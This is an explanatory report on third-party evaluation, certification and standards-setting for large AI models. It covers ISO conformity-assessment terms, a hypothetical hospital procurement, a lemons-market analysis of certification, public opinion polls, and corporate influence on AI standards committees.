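# Third-party evaluation and standards for large AI models as a way to build trust in a domestic AI industry

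## What do evaluation, certification and standards mean for large AI models?

In third-party evaluation of large AI models, organisations that neither build nor buy the models test them and check the companies that build them, known as developers. A large model is a general-purpose AI model, usually a language model, that is trained on very large amounts of data and used in many different products. Several governments hope that outside checks against agreed standards will make buyers and the public more willing to trust models from their own country's industry. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) argues that independent checks raise confidence in AI, which leads to adoption and growth.

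Most of the vocabulary of evaluation and certification is older than the AI industry. Standards bodies developed it for manufactured goods, under the general name of conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), which contains the official definitions and is published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Somebody must therefore specify the requirements first, and many of the difficulties with large models begin at this step.

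### Who does the checking

ISO sorts assessments by the checker's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer, consumer group or government purchasing office does. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

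ISO counts an assessment as first-party, not third-party, when the assessor works on the developer's behalf and under its control, even if the assessor is an outside consultant. For example, safety tests are still first-party if a developer pays a firm to run them from the developer's own script. ISO also distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome), since an assessor that no other organisation controls can still want a particular result.

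ISO lists regulators that enforce consumer protection law as an example of second parties, because they represent users, but AI researchers tend to count government testers as third parties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, classifies the British AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's AI testing and standards body, as third parties.

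### What the checker does

ISO defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. AI researchers more often use the term "evaluation", which has a looser meaning. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that operate them. For example, asking a model five hundred medical questions and scoring the answers is an evaluation. They use "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for how much computing power it used in training.

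An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, and usually covers much more than one model. The auditor settles the criteria beforehand, then collects evidence from records, interviews, test results and security arrangements. For example, a model might do well in every test while its developer has no working procedure for withdrawing it after an accident. An auditor should catch this problem, which an evaluator who only tests the model would miss.

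Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements. When a developer makes the same statement about its own model, ISO calls it a declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a defined kind of work. An accredited laboratory can still get a result wrong, and its accreditor has not approved the products the laboratory tests.

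The requirements usually come from a standard, a published document in which a committee has agreed what a product, test or organisation must satisfy. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them mandatory.

### From committee to regulator

Committees write standards. The one for electric kettles, for example, sets limits for such things as the temperature of the handle. The international committee for AI is SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and IEC run together. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a release by the Singapore government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, announced more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts for the subcommittee's April 2026 meeting. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, and its *Conformity assessment* directs anyone who wants one to an outside certification body.

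A laboratory then tests the kettle. The general standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, covers their competence, impartiality and consistent operation, however many staff they have (IEC, 2017).

The laboratory's report goes to a certifier, which works under ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The certifier reviews whether the tests were suitable and sufficient, decides whether they demonstrate conformity, and only then issues a statement. Some schemes also require repeated checks, which ISO calls surveillance. BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* describes schemes that begin with testing and a review of the supplier's quality management, after which the certifier keeps taking samples from the production line and the open market. (BSI is Britain's national standards body,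 and it also sells testing and certification.) If the certifier finds that the product no longer conforms, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

The accreditor checks the laboratory and the certifier, and is itself covered by a general standard, ISO/IEC 17011. WordDisk's *ISO 17025* dates the first laboratory accreditation body, in Australia, to 1947. Accreditors also recognise one another's work across borders, which spares exporters a second round of tests. The Singapore Accreditation Council (2026) reported that the accreditors' two world associations merged on 1 January 2026 to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

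Evaluation and certification can take place without any legal consequence. ISO says that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself. A regulator or legislature decides whether to ignore the certificate, accept it as evidence or forbid sale without it. The European Union's AI Act takes a middle course. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an AI system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the law, provided that the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal.

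### A hospital buys a language model

A hypothetical hospital wants software to draft discharge letters from ward notes, and would like to buy the underlying language model from a domestic developer. If the institutions that exist for kettles all had counterparts for language models, the purchase would be fairly routine. A standard would set, among other things, how often a draft may leave out a drug allergy. An accredited laboratory would run the model on test cases, and an accredited certifier would review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate for a named version and a named use. The health regulator would already have said what the certificate is worth, and the hospital would check that it is genuine and then negotiate the price.

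In late 2026 the hospital cannot do this, partly because there is no finished international standard for testing the kind of model it wants. Singapore proposed one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, in April 2026. It covers benchmarking (scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks) and red teaming (attacking it on purpose to find its failures). ISO lists it as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. Even the finished standard may not give the hospital its allergy limit, since ISO describes it as covering how to assess such systems, interpret the results and report them. A pass mark for discharge letters would probably have to come from somewhere else. Government testing institutes have moved a little faster. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guide from a ten-member network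 that includes Kenya and the European Union, but nobody can certify a model against that guidance.

The developer may well be able to show a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in 2023. An organisation that follows the standard has an AI policy, assesses its AI risks, sets objectives and keeps improving its procedures. The certificate therefore covers the developer's process for finding and treating risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that it is no evidence that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes the standard from a technical specification for individual systems. The hospital can learn something useful from the certificate about how the company is run, but not whether the system handles allergies correctly.

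The rest of the certification system works for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS, the British national accreditor, ran a pilot and counted seven certifiers in the first group and 12 more organisations behind them. It gave its first accreditation to BSI, which announced it on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). Because 42001 covers a management system and not a product, certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and its AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, instead of ISO/IEC 17065. The hospital can therefore trace the developer's certificate to a certifier and the certifier to a national accreditor, but the process does not require anyone to test the model on a discharge letter.

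The hospital can buy a test such as BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, an independent service with defined and measurable criteria for organisations that have adapted a language model. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported the launch in October. Because such services have no common standard, another laboratory could choose other criteria, and the hospital would struggle to compare the two reports.

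A hospital buying a language model would also struggle to find out whether the laboratory that tested it is competent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which covers the private assessors that some US laws and bills would designate or license, concludes that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet. That is slightly too strong as a worldwide claim. On 18 May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit firms that test generative AI, and planned to open it by the third quarter (EDB, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026). Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months, and involves assessing the firm's testing against guidelines such as a Singapore government starter kit (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Tester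 Accreditation Programme*). In the United States, the accreditor ANAB has accredited the chip company NVIDIA's inspection laboratory for robots and other physical AI (ANAB, 2026). Neither scheme yet gives much help to a hospital elsewhere that is choosing a language model.

A certifier that wanted to fill the gap would be working from drafts. The international guidance on building a certification scheme for AI systems, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), was open for comment at the German standards institute until 3 November 2026. In 2025 the UK government considered certifying the methods of AI assurance firms and accrediting the firms themselves, but judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of either. One of its worries was that a certificate could lead people to think experts agree on a method when they do not.

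The law does not supply what the committees have left out either. EU law puts duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, including adversarial testing of the riskiest ones. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor EN 18286, the new European quality management standard for high-risk AI systems, which BSI published in July 2026, was designed for those duties.

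The hospital will probably read the developer's own test results, ask for the 42001 certificate, perhaps pay for a test, and try the model on a few hundred old cases. Most of its evidence about the model itself would then be what ISO calls first-party or second-party.

### Why a kettle is easier

Committees will finish some of these drafts. Other difficulties lie in the object, and a finished standard would not remove them.

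Unlike a kettle, a language model has many uses. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of one model that can both sort job applicants and draft emails, and argue that only some uses call for an independent evaluation. They want every finding tied to a defined service, with its version, users, data, connected tools and exclusions specified. A finding about discharge letters on a cardiology ward would then not apply to the children's ward without further review, and certainly not to the model's brand as a whole.

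That sounds expensive, and an alternative is to check the model once, at the developer, so that every buyer can rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues tend to favour this approach because improvements made by the developer reach every product built on the model. They argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. They also accept that high-risk settings need their own additional assessments. The hospital has reason to want both kinds of check, because an audit of the developer cannot show how the model handles this hospital's abbreviations, and a trial on old cases cannot show how well the developer protects patients' data.

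A certifier can learn about a whole production run from a few kettles because the factory intends them all to be alike. An assessment of an AI model can go out of date, because the developer adjusts the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Certification can take much longer than that. A 2021 survey cited by the UK government found that approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure computer products, took six months to a year on average. At that speed, a certifier would regularly be approving models that the hospital had stopped using. The hospital could insist on a frozen version, but it would then miss later repairs. Singapore's programme warns buyers that an assessment does not cover changes made after it. Brundage and colleagues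 would have auditors attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when the conditions fail, and would add automated monitoring between the deeper reviews, as a much faster version of what ISO has long called surveillance.

The last difficulty is access to information. A laboratory can buy a kettle and test it without asking anyone. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, an outsider can send it questions and read the answers, but needs the developer's permission for nearly everything else. Developers that publish their models for download give up part of this control. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading developers hold most of the data, logs and deeper forms of access, so they can largely decide what gets assessed, who assesses it and what the public hears about it. The UK government found that some firms feared exposing commercially confidential material, while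 others did not know what an assessor needs and worried about sharing too much. Even with full access, an evaluator could run only a finite number of tests, so some statistical uncertainty would remain. Buyers have less evidence than evaluators do, and Kalkar and colleagues report that organisations adopting other companies' AI rarely get the developer information they need to evaluate it in their own setting.

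## Why would third-party evaluation make people trust a country's AI industry?

The main economic argument for outside evaluation starts with Akerlof (1970). *The Market for "Lemons"* studied markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In the used-car market, buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") offer what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars refuse to sell at that price. Their withdrawal lowers the average quality, so buyers reduce their offers and more owners withdraw.

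This can continue until trade stops. In Akerlof's example, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same thing happens at every other price, because buyers always value the cars on offer at three-quarters of the asking price.

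Buyers of AI models have a similar problem. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, Kahn (2026) reported in January that the leading companies published many of their own test results, and that consumers, businesses and governments had to trust what the companies said.

### What a test does to the market

Suppose that half of the models on sale in a country are good and half are bad. A good model is worth 100 to a buyer and costs its developer 80 to supply. A bad model is worth 40 and costs less than 40 to supply. Without a test, a buyer has an even chance of getting either and will pay up to 70. Developers of good models would lose at least 10 on every sale, so they leave. Buyers realise that only bad models remain, and the price falls to 40. Each unsold good model would have created 20 of value. Akerlof counts this lost honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty,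 along with what cheated buyers lose.

Now an evaluator tests every model. Good models always pass, and bad ones pass with probability f. If buyers know f, they will pay (100 + 40f) / (1 + f) for a model that has passed, which is the average value of the models that pass.

| Chance that a bad model passes (f) | Share of passed models that are good | What buyers would pay | Left for a good developer after costs |
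|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 94.5 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 80 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 73.3 | −6.7 |

Good developers stay only if f is at most 0.5. With a more lenient test, where f is 0.8, buyers would pay 73.3 if good developers stayed, but these developers cannot cover their costs at that price. Once they leave, every certificate belongs to a bad model, so buyers no longer trust the certificates and the price falls back to 40.

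Developers of bad models benefit from a more lenient test, but only up to a point. A model that fails sells for 40, so a bad developer can expect about 45.5 at f = 0.1 and 60 at f = 0.5. If f rises above 0.5, the good developers leave and the bad developer gets 40, like everyone else still selling. A bad developer would do best with a test that is strict for its competitors and lenient for itself.

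The limit on f also depends on what share of the industry's models are good. If only one in five is good, f can be no higher than 0.125. If two-thirds are good, the average untested model is worth 80, and good developers can stay without any test. A country with a weak industry therefore needs a stricter test, but its government may find one harder to accept because most of the country's models would fail.

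The example leaves out the evaluator's fee. At f = 0.1 a good developer has a surplus of 14.5, so a fee above that would drive it out, just as a lenient test would.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

An evaluator that sells certificates also decides how much information they give buyers. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) examines a certifier without competitors. In a range of settings, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

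The certifier can do this because developers will pay to avoid suspicion. Suppose instead that good and bad models both cost almost nothing to supply, and that buyers assume the worst of any model without a certificate. An uncertified model then sells for 40. If the certifier gives every developer a certificate, certified models sell for the average value of 70, so it can charge each developer up to 30 even though buyers learn nothing from the certificate. This would not work in the original example, where good developers need at least 80.

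Lizzeri also found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. This supports having several evaluators, although those that depend on developers for business may compete by being lenient instead.

Certification can also change what developers make. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) concludes that certification gives sellers more reason to supply good products, though quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

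A government designing a certification scheme may inform buyers better with a less detailed certificate, as Asseyer and Weksler (2024) show in *Certification Design with Common Values*. In their model, the seller does not know its own quality at first. It can pay a certifier to find out, and can then hide a bad result. Buyers cannot tell a seller that is hiding a result from one that never took the test. A profit-seeking certifier offers a precise test at a high fee, and only some sellers buy it. A regulator that wants buyers to know as much as possible may prefer a cruder test that is cheap enough for every seller to take.

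Asseyer and Weksler point to two American markets that fit this pattern. Only about half of municipal bonds carry a credit rating, which has around twenty grades, while the much cruder Energy Star label for efficient appliances covers 96% of the dishwasher market. But simple labels withhold information that some buyers need. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that give pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. With a label like this, a hospital that wanted to know how often a model leaves out a drug allergy would learn only that the model had passed.

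### How far a language model is like a used car

Buyers can try a language model before they commit to it, and many can switch to another one later. Akerlof lists guarantees and brand names among the ways markets deal with uncertain quality, and a well-known developer loses future sales if its models disappoint. Buyers may hardly need an evaluator for qualities they can see in daily use, such as whether a discharge letter reads well.

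Rare failures are harder for buyers to detect. If a model leaves out an allergy once in every thousand letters, a hospital that tries it on 300 old cases has about a 74% chance of seeing no such error. The lemons argument is strongest for qualities that buyers cannot easily check, such as the rate of rare errors and the developer's protection of patients' data. A scheme that mostly tests how well models write would add little to what buyers can already see.

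AI developers often don't know exactly what they are selling, since users keep finding failures that the developers missed. Asseyer and Weksler's model, in which the seller is also unsure, is more realistic in this respect than Akerlof's, in which sellers know exactly what they have. An evaluator may tell the developer something new as well as the buyer, so even an honest and confident developer has a reason to pay for the test.

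### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than simply to trust more. To do this, she says, they need evidence they can judge for themselves. She was also sceptical of audits and performance targets, which she thought could distort professional work without helping the public decide whom to trust.

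In the market for models, buyers can trust a test more or less than it deserves. Suppose that bad models pass with probability 0.8, but buyers believe the figure is 0.1. They pay 94.5 for models that are worth 73.3 on average, overpaying by about 21 each time. Every developer is satisfied, and a survey of buyers would make the scheme look like a great success. If the test is strict but buyers believe it is lenient, they offer too little and good developers leave anyway.

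A government therefore needs a strict test and some way for buyers to learn that it is strict. Akerlof makes a similar point about schools, which certify their students' talents. Employers must find the school credible, and good students from unreliable schools suffer when employers do not.

Official statements about trust often leave out how buyers can check a developer's promises. The European Commission (2025) says that developers who sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models "benefit from increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders", because they are open about how they comply with the law. The Commission does monitor whether signatories keep to the code, and they may well deserve the trust. But a buyer learns from a signature only what the developer has promised, and still has to find out whether it kept the promise.

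### Why governments want trust in their own industry

Nothing in the lemons argument depends on where a developer is based. Governments add the national element, for several reasons.

One reason to build trust is to increase adoption at home, which is the UK government's aim in its assurance roadmap. Hospitals and firms may hold back from AI products they cannot judge, but this applies to imported models as much as domestic ones.

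Exports give a government a more specific interest in domestic developers. Foreign buyers who know little about a country's individual companies may judge them all by the country's reputation. Akerlof explains that companies then do too little to improve that reputation because the rewards for good quality go mainly to the whole group. Each seller therefore has an incentive to sell poor goods and rely on the others' reputation. He thought government intervention could leave everyone better off in such cases, and mentions India, where a 1963 law put about 85% of exports under some form of quality control. A state that tests AI models for export would be doing much the same.

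A credible certificate can help a new domestic company compete with large foreign developers, because it partly makes up for the company's lack of a brand that buyers trust. Foreign developers may already have such a brand. Strict evaluation may therefore be worth more to a small developer than to a market leader, if the small developer can afford it.

Governments can act on these motives directly through public procurement. A health ministry that buys only certified models creates demand for certificates even if private buyers don't want them. The ministry can also favour domestic suppliers, either openly or by choosing requirements that foreign developers find hard to meet. If it does so through the requirements, the certificate becomes partly a trade barrier, and buyers learn less about quality from it.

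A fair test may also show that foreign models are better. Evaluation builds trust in a domestic industry only if enough domestic models meet the standard, and a government that has promised that its industry will succeed may not welcome evidence that too few do.

### A promoter as judge

A ministry that promotes AI has good long-term reasons to test models strictly, since one dangerous export can damage the reputation of every other developer in the country. In the short term, however, it has reasons to be lenient. New contracts and investment appear quickly and the minister can announce them, while the harm from a model that should have failed may appear years later, in another country or under another government. As long as buyers believe the test is strict, each additional pass looks like a success for the ministry.

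The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors until Congress voted in 1974 to split it up and give the safety work to a separate body. A similar conflict of interest could arise in AI wherever one ministry is responsible for both growth and testing. CAISI, for instance, has published evaluations of Chinese models, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American business. Its findings may be accurate, but a buyer in a third country has reason to want them confirmed by an evaluator with less at stake.

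Even if private evaluators do the work, the government may still choose them, set the pass mark or decide which models need a test. Akerlof warned that institutions that deal with uncertain quality tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

### What people tell pollsters

Recent polls find that very large majorities of Americans favour independent checks on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% support requiring companies that develop AI systems to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 9% oppose it. The poll surveyed 1,202 US adults between 24 and 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is more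 convincing evidence of support than simple approval of safety would be.

In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may want independent standards because they distrust the industry, but Quinnipiac's figures do not show whether they would trust it more once the standards existed.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closer to third-party evaluation. In its June survey of 1,690 US adults, 89% favoured requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 11% opposed it. Those figures don't show how many people were unsure, and many may have been. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or the developer Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have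 an opinion.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, which are government-approved private assessors, and 17% had a negative one. These are the best-known figures on IVOs, but Fathom campaigns for the idea. It calls IVOs a key part of its work on governance, and a California State Assembly analysis names it as the sponsor of a bill that would create them. Fathom is a nonprofit that says it takes no corporate donations, so its interest is in the policy and not in selling evaluations. Its summary describes an IVO as independent and expert-led but omits the wording of the poll question. If respondents heard a similar description, their mostly positive response is not surprising.

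For a companion report, *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), Fathom interviewed 2,036 people in August and September 2025, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, and asked how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Independent experts, "including those from groups representing the public interest", were trusted most, at 56%, compared with 50% for technology companies that develop AI and 42% for federal agencies. Fathom concludes that Americans trust independent experts "far more" than government or industry, which is fair for the federal government, but the six-point lead over the companies is modest. The companies' 50% also looks high beside Quinnipiac's result a year later. Opinion may have changed, and people may answer differently about companies than about their leaders.

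Like Fathom's earlier poll, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI.

Support weakens when a question involves national competition. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 86% considered trust and verification important, but people split 49 to 41 when choosing between international coordination on advanced AI and the United States keeping full control of its own course. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, though Claims Journal points out that nobody knows how those people rank competition against safety. A government that relaxed its tests to win a technological race might therefore lose less public support than the 86% figure suggests.

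### Do labels change what people do?

Experiments can show whether a label affects people's trust, which opinion polls cannot. In an early one, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, chosen to match the census. They compared people's reactions to low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI with and without a certification label. The label increased trust and stated willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy, but it did less for their doubts about how well the AI worked.

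A later study, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024), was less encouraging. It found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits Akerlof's remark about credible certifiers, and it is a problem for a government that hopes to create trust with a new and unknown testing body. The body would have to earn a reputation by failing some models before its seal could increase trust much.

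Both studies measured how people said they felt about a system but not what they later bought, and stated trust may be a poor guide to buying. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, describes public trust as "closely tied to adoption and use", but a Quinnipiac University Poll from March 2026 found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinions of it worsened and their trust stayed low. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* gives the sample as 1,397 adults. People may use a product they distrust because it is convenient or because their employer chose it.

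Nobody appears to have measured whether third-party evaluation of large models increases their adoption, at home or abroad. Energy Star's 96% share of the dishwasher market shows that manufacturers want the label, but not whether the label sells more dishwashers. A researcher could compare a developer's sales before and after certification, but companies that pay for certificates may already be growing faster than the rest. A better test would offer free evaluations to a random half of the developers that apply and compare how many contracts each group wins.

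## Who writes the standards for large models, and what say do companies have?

A test's strictness depends largely on the document that sets its criteria. For large models, the people who write these documents often work for the companies that will have to follow them. This may be hard to avoid, since few others know the subject well, but it gives developers a chance to make the tests easier to pass.

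### From proposal to publication

Suppose somebody wants an international standard to limit how often a language model may leave a drug allergy out of a discharge letter. A national standards body such as Britain's BSI would usually propose it, with a title and a scope. The other national bodies on the committee then vote. Under ISO's rules, two-thirds of those voting must agree, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five must promise to send experts. If the proposed scope covers only "guidance on assessing clinical text", the committee will probably never set a limit.

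A working group writes the text. National bodies nominate its members, who speak for themselves and, in practice, for their employers. A convenor runs the meetings and an editor maintains the draft. The group decides by consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. A few persistent objectors can hold up a clause for months, even though consensus does not require unanimity.

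Members comment on each draft by naming a clause, giving a reason and proposing new wording. A small change in wording can greatly weaken a requirement such as "The developer shall keep omissions below one in ten thousand letters". Changing "shall" to "should" makes it a recommendation, which a developer can ignore while still conforming to the standard. Changing the number to "an appropriate level" lets the developer decide what is appropriate.

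A mature draft goes to all the national bodies for an enquiry, where they vote and comment again. The draft guidance on AI certification schemes had reached this stage by late 2026. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If the group then makes technical changes, the national bodies vote on the final text. ISO publishes the standard, sells copies and reviews it at least every five years.

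The standards bodies do not pay the experts, so employers usually do. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that experts typically cover their own travel and hotels, and that national bodies charge membership fees. The EU subsidises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. According to the European Commission, they receive about €4.2 million a year in total for all their standards work, only part of which concerns AI. The EU also funds some individual experts through a programme called StandICT, whose fellows include a convenor listed for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the new European quality management standard.

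Attending meetings is therefore expensive for nearly everyone except large developers. Most attendees write very little. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. An expert who brings finished paragraphs can have far more influence than one who can only vote or object.

### Four drafting routes

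The main bodies that draft for large models give the job of writing to different people.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who approves it | How outsiders can comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts nominated by national bodies | National bodies | Through their national body |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts nominated by national bodies | National bodies, then the Commission before the standard has legal effect | In a public enquiry |
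| EU code of practice | Independent chairs | The Commission and member states | By registering and responding to drafts |
| NIST zero drafts | US government staff | NIST, then a private standards body | By email, on the public record |

SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, and followed it in 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, which covers, among other things, what certifiers' auditors must know about AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that standards such as 42001 mainly address narrow AI systems, and that committees largely developed them before general-purpose models emerged. When Corporate Europe Observatory examined SC 42, companies had a strong position on it. A Huawei executive chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA were among the convenors of its working groups.

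JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European bodies whose members are the national standards bodies. It writes standards for the AI Act, following a request from the European Commission in May 2023. A timeline from the Council of the EU gives the original deadline as April 2025 and the revised one as August 2026. The standards cover high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, so they affect a large model mainly when somebody builds it into such a system.

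The committee's first standard written for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication at the end of July. The Commission then reviewed the standard and gave it legal effect by citing it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October. Much of the rest is unfinished, with 18 documents published and 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Companies have more time than they expected because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

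Delays have changed who drafts the standards. In October 2025, the two bodies asked JTC 21 to let a small group of experts who were already active finish six of its most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The working groups would give final comments on the drafts before a public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

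That leaves outsiders with little influence on the first version. Anyone in a member country can comment at the enquiry stage without joining a standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But if a hospital objected to a vague limit on errors at that stage, the standard might be published with the limit unchanged, and the hospital would have to wait for a revision. The shortcut was not used for EN 18286, the one standard that now has legal effect, which did go to a formal vote. The Commission still wants the system to move faster, and in October 2026 it proposed reforms that would also increase the representation of smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

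For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs to write it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Participants could respond to each draft, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory, developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend. The chairs released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. The code covers transparency, copyright and safety, and includes a commitment to outside evaluation of the riskiest models. The Commission endorsed it, and by August most of the leading American developers had signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

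The United States leaves most standards to private bodies. NIST, the government's standards institute, published its own voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It also tries to give private bodies a better start by writing "zero drafts" of standards for them to finish. NIST picks a topic after consultation, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft, revises it in response to comments and submits it to a private standards body, which can change it.

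The pilot has two zero drafts. One gives guidance on what companies should publish about their models and datasets. Its initial public draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September. The other, on testing and evaluation, is still an outline. It will give organisations a general framework but will not focus on specific test methods, so a hospital should not expect it to set an allergy limit either.

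Large developers also write guidance without going through any of these bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical reports on topics such as safety evaluations, which Ziosi and colleagues class as specific guidance that is easy to update. The Forum can move quickly because its members need only agree among themselves. Its reports can become first drafts of standards in ISO's sense, though they are not such standards themselves, because a working group that needs text will look at what already exists. Evaluators have also begun to write guidance for their own work with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations.

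### Why companies have a place at the table

Standards committees need the knowledge of developers, who have seen their models fail in use and know which measurements can be repeated and which change with the wording of a question. Without it, a committee might set a limit that no test can measure. Outside experts are also scarce. The academic who convenes JTC 21's working group on data and bias asked for help in his slides, including with measures of bias (Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). China's task force for large-model standards also relies on developers.

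A voluntary standard also protects nobody if companies find it unworkable and ignore it. The European Commission says that companies are the main users of harmonised standards. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude the companies that provide AI systems.

These are good reasons to consult developers, but somewhat weaker reasons to let them write the standards. A developer can tell a committee that its model omits an allergy from one in a thousand letters, and that reducing this to one in ten thousand would double the cost. But the developer has no special authority on how many omissions patients should accept. Corporate Europe Observatory makes a similar point about the AI Act, which requires risks to be "acceptable" but leaves much of that word's meaning to be defined in the standards.

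### What companies might do with it

The most common complaint is that companies push for vague duties. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards that "focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". An anonymous expert who sat on both committees said that lobbying by technology companies had often kept ISO/IEC texts to recommendations, because requirements cost industry money.

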